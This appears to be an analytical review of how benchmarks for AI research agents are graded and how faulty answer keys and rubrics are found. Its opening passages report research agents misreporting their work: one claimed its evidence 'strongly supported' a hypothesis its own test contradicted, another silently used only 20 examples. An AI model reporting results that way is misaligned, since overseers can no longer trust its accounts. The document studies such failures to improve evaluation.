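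One of the reproductions shows why graders need to check the evidence as well as the conclusion. A research agent studied the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, and reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when the agent tested the circuit it had found, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance, which is worse than retaining none. A grader that only compared the agent's conclusion with the published one could easily have passed the reproduction. MechEvalAgent failed it because the evidence contradicted the claim.

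In another reproduction, about acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 and MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The difference is about 9%, so the project failed the item requiring a match within 5%, although it would have earned a B on Kohler and colleagues' scale. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The tight tolerance helped expose a real fault here, but only because the grader could inspect the code to see why the numbers differed.

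Bai and colleagues ran the grader three times on each project and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. Under this rule, its verdicts matched those of human experts on a little over 80% of items. Agreement rose to 89.4% when they required only two passes out of three.

Majority voting across three runs rejects less good work than requiring all three to pass an item, but it also accepts more bad work. Suppose each run passes a good item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All three runs pass it 73% of the time, and at least two do so 97% of the time. If each run passes a bad item with probability 0.2, the unanimous rule accepts it about 1% of the time and the majority rule about 10%.

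MechEvalAgent's 89.4% agreement with the human experts is less impressive than it seems, because most checklist items pass. The experts found 87 failures, and the checklist produces roughly 600 verdicts over the 30 projects. If each failure was a verdict on one item, a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent was more useful than such a grader, since it caught 67 of the 87 failures and reported 51 that the experts had not recorded. The experts who later reviewed its reasoning mostly agreed with it. However, only one expert graded each project, and all three experts had also co-written the study, so the results don't show how often two independent people would have agreed.

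Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous checklist items. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on whether the code was redundant only 30–40% of the time. Random errors would not push agreement below that of a coin toss, so they must have understood the item differently. When a research agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, MechEvalAgent called the copy redundant and the experts did not. The checklist exempts code that adds new information, but either reading of that exemption is defensible. Ambiguity also made verdicts differ between runs. Voting reduces that variation but does not correct a misreading that the runs share, so Bai and colleagues would need to specify in the checklist whether copied code counts as redundant when its inputs are new.

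## Benchmarks that combine fixed answers and rubrics

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) applies two grading methods to the same responses, which lets researchers see how the method affects scores. It uses 70 management-consulting tasks, such as deciding whether a car-parts maker should enter the European market. Research agents from OpenAI (o3), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) attempted every task, producing 210 responses. A consultant graded each response against a list of yes-or-no checks, 14.9 per task on average, and also rated it from 0 to 3 on data accuracy, reasoning, relevance, calculations and format.

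### Checks and ratings for the same responses

The combined score gives the two parts equal weight:

score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × 100 × r/3

V is the percentage of checks passed, and r is the average of the five ratings. A stricter version sets the score to 0 if any rating is 0. Asthana and colleagues accept a response only if V is at least 80%, r is at least 2.5, and no rating is 0.

| Measure | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
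|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average rating (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Combined score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Combined score, strict | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Tasks won on strict score (ties shared) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 18.8 |

The agents rank in the same order on the checks and the ratings, though the gaps differ. On the checks, Gemini is 2 points behind o3 and almost 10 ahead of Claude. On the ratings, rescaled to 100 points, it is 7 behind o3 and 4 ahead of Claude. Cutting the weight of the checks to about a fifth of the total did not change the order.

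Other choices affected the results more. The zero rule increased o3's lead over Claude from 11 points to 23. Seven of o3's responses had a rating of 0, but all seven got 0 on every rating, so the rule barely lowered their scores. Claude had 29 responses with at least one 0, but most of the ratings on those responses were higher, so the rule lowered Claude's score by nearly 12 points. The mix of tasks also affected the ranking. Claude led on tasks that required the agent to work out hidden intermediate steps, with 65.0 against 46.7 for o3 and 19.5 for Gemini, but came last on tasks with a strict output format, with 12.8. In an earlier round of 42 tasks, Claude came first and o3 last. Some results from that round remain in the paper's appendices.

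Across all responses, the rank correlation between checks and ratings was 0.80. This overstates how closely two independent gradings would agree. The same consultant gave the ratings and marked the checks by hand, even though Asthana and colleagues call the checks deterministic. A second consultant then reviewed the grades, with instructions to question mismatches such as a high pass rate on numerical checks and a low rating for calculations.

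Even so, the two methods often led to different decisions. Of the 59 responses that passed at least 80% of their checks, 30 failed on the ratings. Thirteen of the 30 had no rating below 2, which means "adequate", and failed because their average was below 2.5. Another 12 had exactly one rating below 2: five for calculations, four for data accuracy and three for format. With about 15 checks per task, a response can fail three of them, including the one on the final number, and still reach 80%.

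The fixed checks can also be wrong. In one published example, the agent must calculate a manufacturer's annual costs in crores of rupees (a crore is ten million). The stored solution multiplies 103 rupees by 1,500,000 units and gets 154.5 crore, but the product is 154.5 million rupees, or 15.45 crore. Unless the production volume is a misprint, an agent that converted the units correctly would fail the checks on the two annual costs and the savings.

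Another example compares a fixed shipping contract at $9.9 million with a variable price that depends on the current cost of fuel. The stored decision is to sign the contract, on the assumption that fuel costs more than $612 a ton, but the same solution puts the price of fuel at roughly $600 to $650. At $605, the variable option costs $9.85 million, which is less than the contract and within the accepted range for that figure. An agent that correctly recommended the variable option would fail the check on the decision. A rubric based on the same solution would have the same fault.

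### Designing tasks with one defensible answer

Li and Ho (2026) designed the genetics problems in *GeneBench* for OpenAI so that each would have only one defensible answer. They argue that real data rarely allow this, because competent analysts can make different choices about which samples to exclude or which statistical model to use. An answer key based on real data records the result of one combination of choices.

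*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a harder version with 129 problems, adds that such mismatches accumulate. Suppose a problem has six decision points, the median in both versions, and at each one a competent agent has a 10% chance of making a sound choice that the problem's author did not foresee and that changes the answer. Then 0.9⁶, or 53%, of competent analyses would match the key. With 13 decision points, the maximum, the figure would be 25%. The benchmark would look very difficult, but many of the recorded failures would be correct answers.

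Li and Ho therefore simulate the data. Because they know how the data were generated, they can determine which analysis is right and include evidence that rules out the alternatives. The reference answer is the result of applying that analysis to the data, and it may differ from the value used in the simulation. If they simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and got 54 heads, the reference answer for the estimated probability of heads would be 0.54, since no agent could recover 0.50 from those tosses.

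They then run ablations, repeating the analysis with a plausible mistake to confirm that the result clearly differs from the reference. They also check that small, reasonable changes, such as a slightly different cut-off for poor-quality samples, do not change the grade. Finally, they set a tolerance for differences between implementations.

One problem asks which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest effect on untreated cholesterol among 520 people invited to a study. Some take statins, which lower their measured cholesterol. People with high cholesterol were more likely to attend the blood test, and two of the variants have faulty data. An agent that corrects for all of this finds variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy and an average cholesterol level of 123.09 mg/dL. An agent that simply excludes people on statins gets the wrong answer, for a reason that is clear from the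 data.

A program can grade such answers without a judge. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* presents this as an advantage over rubrics, whose scores can depend on the judge model and on how much the agent writes.

Simulation did not remove every ambiguity. According to the first *GeneBench* paper, ablations had verified that each of its 103 problems had a single defensible answer. Li and Ho later withdrew three of them because of fatal flaws and substantially redesigned 54, partly to make them harder. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for the new version and found several ways a correct answer could be marked wrong. For a problem about mixed ancestry, one reviewer pointed out a second defensible method, which the grader now accepts. In another, the reference code used the wrong formula for a standard method of estimating genetic correlation, so an agent that applied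 the method properly would have failed.

These faults were hard to find with ablations, because an ablation tests only the alternatives that the designers think of. Outside experts have not reviewed 47 of the current 129 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest standard model in the test, passed 28.7% of the time and never passed 45.7% of the problems. Any problem that rejects correct answers is probably among those it never passed.

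The design also limits which questions the benchmark can include. An author must be able to simulate the data and define one correct quantity, which rules out tasks that require choosing what to investigate, judging how far conflicting studies support a treatment, or proposing a new explanation. Li and Ho acknowledge that simulated data do not reproduce the scale, irregularities and missing documentation of real studies.

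An agent passes only if every graded value is correct. Li and Ho defend this rule by arguing that a company deciding whether to develop a drug needs the right final answer, and that correct intermediate steps do not help if that answer is wrong. In April 2026, they had acknowledged as a limitation that an agent with six of seven decisions right scores the same as one that fails at the start, and said they might move towards rubrics. By June, they planned to keep the pass rate as the main measure and perhaps add a partial score.

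Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes another way to obtain fixed answers, this time from real data. Its 99 questions had to be about facts that researchers had controlled in an experiment or confirmed with a separate test. For example, an agent must name the gene that researchers disabled in a set of samples, or the virus that a laboratory test had already identified in an infected patient.

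Anthropic avoids using scientists' conclusions as reference answers because those conclusions reflect subjective choices, a weakness it sees in BixBench. Its example is research on metformin, a diabetes drug. A 2011 paper linked a genetic variant to patients' response to the drug, a trial a year later found no link in people at risk of diabetes, and a pooled analysis in 2012 found a weaker link than first reported. A grader using an answer key based on any one of these studies could mark a sound analysis wrong.

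Because the answers do not come from an expert's analysis, the benchmark can also reward agents for finding what experts miss. Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 questions, and for 23 questions none of the experts got the right answer. Claude Mythos Preview got about 30% of those 23 right. Each question's author had to submit an analysis showing that the data contained the relevant signal, but Anthropic says this doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it without knowing the answer. Questions that no person or model has solved may therefore be impossible.

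Requiring a confirmed fact excludes many of biology's main questions. Anthropic mentions that researchers still do not know for certain how metformin works, so its benchmark could not include that question. Even when a fact is certain, the grader must recognise different names for the same answer, such as TP53 and p53.

### Grading open-ended biology with rubrics

Liu, Ho and colleagues present 750 OpenAI tasks in *LifeSciBench* that can't be answered with a single value. They argue that an agent can reach the right conclusion with the wrong evidence or omit an essential caveat, and that sound partial work deserves credit.

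One task describes an experiment on mice with human immune cells in their brains and asks whether it provides enough evidence for a new Alzheimer's drug. The intended answer is no. A fixed-answer grader could check only that answer, which an agent would guess correctly half the time. The rubric gives 5 of its 72 points for the correct answer and the other 67 for identifying specific limitations of the experiment, such as its failure to show how the drug would affect the immune system outside the brain.

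The rubric gives credit for reasoning, but it can score a wrong conclusion far above a right one. An agent that listed every limitation in the rubric and then wrongly concluded that the evidence was sufficient would score 67/72, or 93%. An agent that reached the right conclusion but supported it only with valid limitations missing from the rubric would score 7%.

Like Sharma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues had experts write the rubrics. The 173 writers had PhDs and industry experience, and produced 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion was supposed to cover a single claim that a grader could mark as met or not met. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and if a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts had to agree on an answer. Reviewers also checked that the rubric required nothing the question had not asked for.

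At least one published task seems to break that last rule. The task is to recommend the "1–2 most promising" therapies for a patient with cervical cancer and to provide figures on the recommended targets. The rubric gives points for five possible targets and two specific drugs. Although a single recommendation is allowed, an answer that gets the whole tissue analysis right but discusses only one of these drugs and its target earns at most 47 of the 76 points shown (62%). The benchmark's pass mark is 70%. The published rubric leaves out criteria about figures for the other targets. If each target has as many points for its figures as the one shown in full, the maximum falls to 53%.

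A separate group of 453 experts assessed the finished tasks, and in 96.6% of their ratings they agreed that the task was a strong test overall. This supports the choice of tasks but does not measure how often the rubrics reject good answers. Liu and colleagues also had experts grade a sample of responses to check the automated grader, but do not report the agreement figures.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports both the average share of points, called the normalised score, and the pass rate, which is the share of responses that reach 70%. It explains that a response can be useful without meeting every requirement. The five models tested rank in the same order on both measures. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, leads with a score of 0.576 and a pass rate of 36.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.519 and 25.7%.

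The order can change if one model gives a few complete answers and another gives many nearly complete ones. Here are two invented models on five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Normalised score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 60% |
| Model B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 20% |

Model B has the higher normalised score, but Model A has the higher pass rate. Both measures are valid, but the pass rate is much more sensitive to a slightly harsh grader. If the grader scored every answer 0.04 too low, the true normalised scores would be 0.56 for Model A and 0.72 for Model B. Model A's pass rate would still be 60%, but Model B's would rise from 20% to 80%, putting Model B ahead on both measures.

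On 109 of the 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation incomplete. Narrow criteria like those in the cancer task may also account for some of the lost points, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

### Why different tasks cannot isolate the effect of grading

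OpenAI's FrontierScience has one track with short fixed answers and another with rubrics. A response can pass the rubric track with as few as seven of ten points, but a short answer must match the reference.

A model's scores on the two tracks will differ for reasons besides grading, because the tasks differ too. The same problem arises when comparing *GeneBench-Pro* with *LifeSciBench*, which have four models in common:

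| Model | *GeneBench-Pro*, fixed answers | *LifeSciBench*, rubric pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.5% | 13.0% |

All four models score higher under the rubrics, and Gemini overtakes GPT-5.4. *GeneBench-Pro* requires long statistical analyses without internet access, while *LifeSciBench* covers a much wider range of work and allows browsing. Either difference could explain the results even if both benchmarks graded every answer perfectly, so the results don't show that rubrics are more lenient or that they favour Gemini.

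Researchers would have to grade the same responses against both a fixed answer and a rubric to isolate the effect of the grading method. They could do this on FrontierScience by storing a short final answer for each rubric task that has one, then comparing the two verdicts on each response. Experts would still need to judge any responses where the verdicts differed.

### Converting rubrics into programs

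Scale AI, which builds training tasks for agents, grades some outputs with both programs and a model judge. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using examples from computer-use agents, which operate ordinary office software.

Some programmatic graders give no partial credit. In one task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, an agent must read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model gets 0 and two weaker models get 1. Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but one task can't establish that, since the stronger model may have made a mistake that the weaker ones avoided. Their other example, a scheduling task, is clearer. An agent that arranges the meeting but formats an entry slightly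 differently gets zero, the same score as an agent that does nothing.

Rubrics can give credit for such work, but a judge may apply them inconsistently. Scale's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect reference memo only 0.5 after the software that prepared the memo for grading dropped its charts. The score rose to 0.98 after Shi and colleagues added a model that could read the charts.

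Scale starts with rubrics written by people and replaces each item that a program can check accurately, such as a count or a file format, with a program. The judge grades the rest. When Shi and colleagues graded the same outputs both ways, the programs also passed 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. They give no figure for the items the judge had failed, where disagreements could have revealed correct work that the judge rejected.

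Writing programs that catch serious errors was harder. Coding models wrote 603 checks for 38 tasks, and the reference answers passed all of them. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in each reference document, an error that would make the document useless in practice. The score stayed at 1.0 on 25 tasks and fell by between 0.4% and 10.7% on the other 13. With about 16 checks per task, failing one check of average weight lowers the score by only about 6%.

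Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate, a rule that fails the whole document if its main number is wrong, together with partial credit for the other items. A gate would stop an agent from passing the Alzheimer's task with the wrong conclusion. It would also increase the penalty for disagreeing with a faulty reference. In the shipping task, an agent that correctly chose the variable price would lose all its credit instead of one check. Benchmark builders who add a gate should therefore corrupt a correct answer and confirm that it fails, as Scale did, and also rewrite a correct answer in other valid units, terms and layouts and confirm that it still passes.

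## Systematic searches for faulty answer keys and grading rules

Rewriting or corrupting an answer tests one grader at a time, so on a benchmark with thousands of questions, researchers first have to decide which ones to check. They have searched whole benchmarks in several ways. Experts can read and revise every question, or a language model can compare the files that make up a task. Researchers who have only a table of past results can look for questions that weak models pass and strong ones fail. If they also have the models' answers, they can look for questions on which many models agree with one another but not with the key.

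### Revision by experts

Phylo sampled questions from the 205 in BixBench, removed some that it judged faulty, and reviewed the rest with domain experts. The review changed 17 of the 50 questions in the resulting set, BixBench-Verified-50. A language model grades 20 of the 50, a string match grades 17, and the other 13 accept any number within a set range.

*BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) divides those changes into 24 faults. Twenty-one were gaps or ambiguities in the question, and three were errors in the reference analysis. The wording changed on all 17 questions, but the stored answer changed on only four. For the other 13, the problem was mostly that the question allowed answers besides the stored one.

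One question asked for the "average density" of certain sites in a genome, which could mean the density over the whole genome or the mean of the chromosomes' densities. If one chromosome has 100 sites in a million DNA letters and another has 100 in 100,000, the overall density is 182 sites per million letters, but the mean of the two densities is 550. Another question did not mention that the reference analysis adjusted for patients' sex. In a third, the stored answer was wrong, and the reference analysis had also counted FAM138A, a non-coding gene, as protein-coding.

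Specifying the method makes the key fair, but it also makes the question easier, because the agent no longer has to choose one. Phylo says it tried not to overcorrect and left out details that a competent expert could fill in. Tu and colleagues still think one revision was unnecessary. It required agents to report a difference as a decimal instead of a percentage, but the language model that graded the question already accepted both.

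Phylo's own agent, Biomni Lab, scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on the new set of 50 questions, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 39.5% and 65.3%. Phylo concludes that a meaningful share of the original failures came from the benchmark, but the two scores cover different sets of questions. Revising 17 of the 50 questions can add at most 34 percentage points, and Biomni Lab gained 36.5, so the choice of questions, or luck, must account for some of the gain. Running the agents on the original wording of the same 50 questions would show how much of the gain came from the revisions.

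A much larger revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, and several models tried to solve each question. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question only if they had positive reason to think it sound, and 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged.

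In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs that kept each question's purpose, and other experts chose between the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are still uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or a question needed rarer expertise.

Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 types, of which five apply to questions, ten to explanations and four to answers. In every subject, the most common fault in answers was being plainly incorrect. In computer science, formatting or notation errors that distorted the meaning made up 94.6% of the faults in questions.

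In one case, the key was wrong because its author confused how a method works in theory with how it runs on hardware. The method was speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original key gave a rate below 1 because a graphics processor can round the two calculations differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, since the method accepts a piece with probability min(1, P/P), where P is the probability both models assign to it. Under the original key, an agent that gave this answer would have failed.

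The 46% overstates how many questions had faults that affected scores, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which graders ignore. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the share of text questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 points on all text questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the text questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

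The seven models with published scores kept their order on the full set, except that the revision broke a tie. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the Qwen model in the table gained about as much as its competitors.

### Models that compare the parts of a task

Tu and colleagues argue that benchmark authors can overlook details missing from a task because the choices they made in their own solutions seem obvious to them. Tu and colleagues' program, BenchGuard, looks for such gaps by comparing a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and software environment. The full comparison needs all four, so it suits tasks that agents solve by writing and running code.

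A language model receives all the parts in one prompt. It works out what the instruction requires, then traces the reference code line by line to see whether the code computes that. It traces the evaluation script in the same way, looking for checks that don't match the instruction and for valid formats that the script would reject. Next it lists the choices that the instruction leaves out and that an agent could not discover, such as a threshold. It ignores missing details that the agent could find in the data, such as a column name. It also looks for missing software and wrong file paths.

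Finally, the model merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding cites the relevant lines of code and has a confidence score, and BenchGuard drops any finding that scores below 0.3. Human experts decide which of the rest are real.

Tu and colleagues ran the program on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as biology and geoscience. Its creators and nine subject experts had already checked it over several rounds, but the audit still found 12 faults that the creators confirmed.

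One of them was in an evaluation script. Parts of the task were inconsistent about whether to write molecules as names or as SMILES strings (text encodings of molecular structure), so an agent could identify the right molecules and still fail because it wrote them in the other form. Three more of the 12 concerned the form of the output: a singular name in place of a plural, an unspecified format, and a wrong path for saving the file. Others were substantive errors, such as confusing a correlation r with R². In a simple linear fit, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.64.

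The table shows how many of the 12 faults each model identified exactly, before and after Tu and colleagues also gave it a program an agent had written for the task. Precision is the share of the model's findings on the faulty tasks that at least partly matched a confirmed fault.

| Model | Faults found | Precision | Faults found with agent's program | Precision with agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
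| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 41% | 8 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 58% | 7 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 47% | 10 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 52% | 10 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 58% | 11 | 68% |
| Any of the five | 11 | not given | 12 | not given |

An agent's program helps because it shows another way to interpret the task. For example, it may produce a correct list in a different order, which reveals that the grading script is too strict.

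The figures for faults found are weaker evidence than they seem. This same auditing process found the 12 faults, so the total would omit any fault that all five models missed. The precision figures exclude all findings on the 90 or so tasks without a confirmed fault, and those findings may all have been false alarms.

BixBench-Verified-50 is a better test because experts had identified its 24 faults separately. Between them, the five models exactly matched 20 of the faults (83.3%). The best single model, Opus 4.6, matched 13. Running all five models on the 50 questions took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

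That price does not include the experts' time. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues say that an expert can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but deciding whether a statistical choice affects an answer can take much longer. At five minutes each, reviewing all 383 findings would take about 32 hours. Keeping only the faults that at least three models found would reduce the work, but it would also cut exact matches from 20 to 11.

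A language model also decided whether each finding matched an expert's revision, and three of the study's six authors work at Phylo, which made the revisions. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* reports lower results from a more independent test, which used faults that benchmark authors acknowledged when they updated their benchmarks. An agent based on GPT-5.4 found between 35% and 60% of these faults when it had to identify the actual cause. Counting every faulty task it flagged, even for the wrong reason, would have overstated its success by up to 54 percentage points.

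Models can also find errors that experts miss. In one BixBench task, the reference code drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the question never mentions. All five models reported this, but the expert review did not. An agent that correctly analysed all the samples could have got a different answer and been marked wrong.

The models were much less consistent at spotting judges that accept only one way of solving a task and so reject other valid methods. GPT-5.4 flagged seven such cases on BixBench, and the other four models flagged none. Tu and colleagues do not say how many of the seven were real.

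AI-assisted audits have changed a major mathematics benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the update a month later, which addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the full dataset. The two percentages may count different kinds of error, but even a third is large for a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted.

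### Questions that strong models fail and weak models pass

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for suspicious questions using only a record of which models passed each question. One of their measures is the item-total correlation, the correlation between the models' results on one question (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and their total scores.

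Here are six invented models on three questions from a benchmark of 100:

| Model | Total score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item-total correlation | | 0.88 | −0.41 | undefined |

Question 1 behaves as expected, since only the stronger models pass. Suppose question 2 is the attention-head task and every model except A finds the right head. B and C write "layer 9, head 6" and pass, while D, E and F write "the seventh head of the tenth layer" and fail. The negative correlation shows that something is wrong. On question 3, every model writes the ordinals and fails. Because the results don't vary, there is no correlation to calculate, and the question looks the same as one that is too hard for all of them.

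A negative value is suspicious only if the benchmark measures a single ability. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that total contains everything the results can tell us about the model's ability, they show, the chance of passing a question must follow the Rasch model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The probability of passing rises with ability on every question, so each question should correlate positively with the total score, apart from random variation.

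Real benchmarks often measure more than one ability. For example, most questions might test statistics while a few test the names of chemicals. If the models that are best at statistics happen to know the least chemistry, sound chemistry questions could correlate negatively with the rest of the benchmark and be flagged. An expert therefore has to read each flagged question before anyone changes it.

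The same reasoning shows which penalties for surface form the method can detect. If the grader passes no wrong answers, a model's chance of a recorded pass is s·p, where p is its chance of answering correctly and s is the chance that the grader accepts its correct answer. When s is the same for every model, s·p still rises with ability, so the correlation weakens but stays positive, even if the grader rejects half of all correct answers.

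When s falls as ability rises, a strong model can score below a weak one, but only if s falls steeply. Suppose a weak model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the grader accepts 95% of its correct answers, so it passes 47.5% of the time. A strong model answers correctly 90% of the time. If the grader accepts 40% of its correct answers, it passes only 36% of the time, and the question looks suspicious. If the grader accepts 80%, it passes 72% of the time and the question looks fine, even though the grader still rejects a correct answer in 18% of the strong model's attempts. On this question, the order reverses only if s is below 0.53 for the strong model.

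A penalty that affects most of the benchmark is harder to detect, because the method compares each question with the strong models' totals, and the penalty lowers those too. Totals can be badly wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before an earlier group of researchers revised the benchmark, and second afterwards.

The method found grading faults of this kind. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, in dollars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models failed if they wrote the answer with two decimal places, like the prices in the question.

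Truong and colleagues applied the approach to nine benchmarks. They ranked each benchmark's questions by a related measure, the average tetrachoric correlation, which compares results on one question with those on each of the others. People then checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real faults.

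The method's usefulness depends on how many faults a reader would find without it. When the researchers examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K in order, they judged about 30 faulty, and about 28 of those were grading problems. At that rate, even a random sample of 50 would contain about 15 faulty questions.

The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle for agentic research benchmarks. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, but many agentic benchmarks have results for only a handful of agents. If a sound question has a true correlation of 0.3 with the total score, the chance that its measured correlation is negative is roughly 20% with ten independent models and less than 1% with 70. With ten agents, a researcher would therefore have to read many sound questions that had been flagged by chance. The method also needs pass-or-fail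 results, and Truong and colleagues leave partial-credit scores to future work.

### Models that agree against the key

Researchers with access to the models' answers can look for questions on which every model gives the same answer, but it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions.

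On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found another 29 wrong keys among the remaining 35 questions and could not settle six. The key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

One question asked what happens to a country's net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

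Unanimous disagreement was thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key on this test, but it missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions compared. The models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those questions, so this check would have missed the other 51 (60%).

Searches that rely on agreement between models are especially likely to miss ambiguous questions, because these tend to divide the models. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys and a second reviewer defended them. Of 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 60 were still flagged after the defence. Only four of these had plainly wrong keys and two had outdated ones, while the other 54 were ambiguous or flawed, or had an equally defensible alternative answer.

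Free-form answers would make the search harder. Multiple-choice answers can be compared by letter, but on an agentic benchmark "layer 9, head 6" (counting from zero) and "the seventh head of the tenth layer" would count as disagreement unless an equivalence judge compared them first. Formatting differences can cause false alarms even in a search of exam questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports a program that looked for repeated questions with conflicting official answers. It flagged 27 groups, but only two contained real conflicts, and in nine the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation.

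### What each search misses

| Search | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert revision | Specialists with enough time | Choices that the experts take for granted |
| Comparison of a task's parts | Instruction, code and evaluation script | Errors that all the parts share |
| Item-total correlation | Pass-or-fail results from dozens of models | Faults that affect all models alike |
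| Unanimous disagreement | Comparable answers from several models | Ambiguities that divide the models |

The attention-head task doesn't specify whether to count layers from zero or one. An expert who always counts from zero might not notice the omission. BenchGuard's model would have a good chance of noticing it, because it is instructed to look for unstated choices that affect the answer. The item-total correlation would be negative only if strong models counted from one much more often than weak models did. Unanimous disagreement would reveal the problem only if every model counted from one.

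None of the searches easily finds a fault that gives models undeserved credit. If the key contains a common misconception that the models share, they all pass, so the question looks easy in a statistical search and shows no disagreement between models. Finding such faults requires people to check questions that no search has flagged. *BioEVAL* (2026), which presents a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review 20 questions that all 21 models had answered correctly, along with the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that every model had solved, and the published counts imply that it upheld flags on at most six of them.

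### Models auditing the keys on which models are scored

Using models to correct an answer key can be circular. If the auditing model makes the same mistakes as the models being tested, it will mark correct keys as faulty and accept wrong answers, and the "corrected" benchmark will reward those mistakes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys, and an auditor that answers 95% of questions correctly objects whenever its answer differs from the key. It would object to about 48 of the 970 correct keys and about 29 of the 30 wrong ones, so more than 60% of its objections would be mistaken. If the benchmark's owners accepted every objection, a tested model that made the same errors as the auditor could gain almost five percentage points for wrong answers.

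Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on questions about images. When the key marked two models wrong on the same question, they had chosen the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. Wrong keys may explain some of the extra agreement, since two models that both find the right answer will also agree. The rest would be shared mistakes, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

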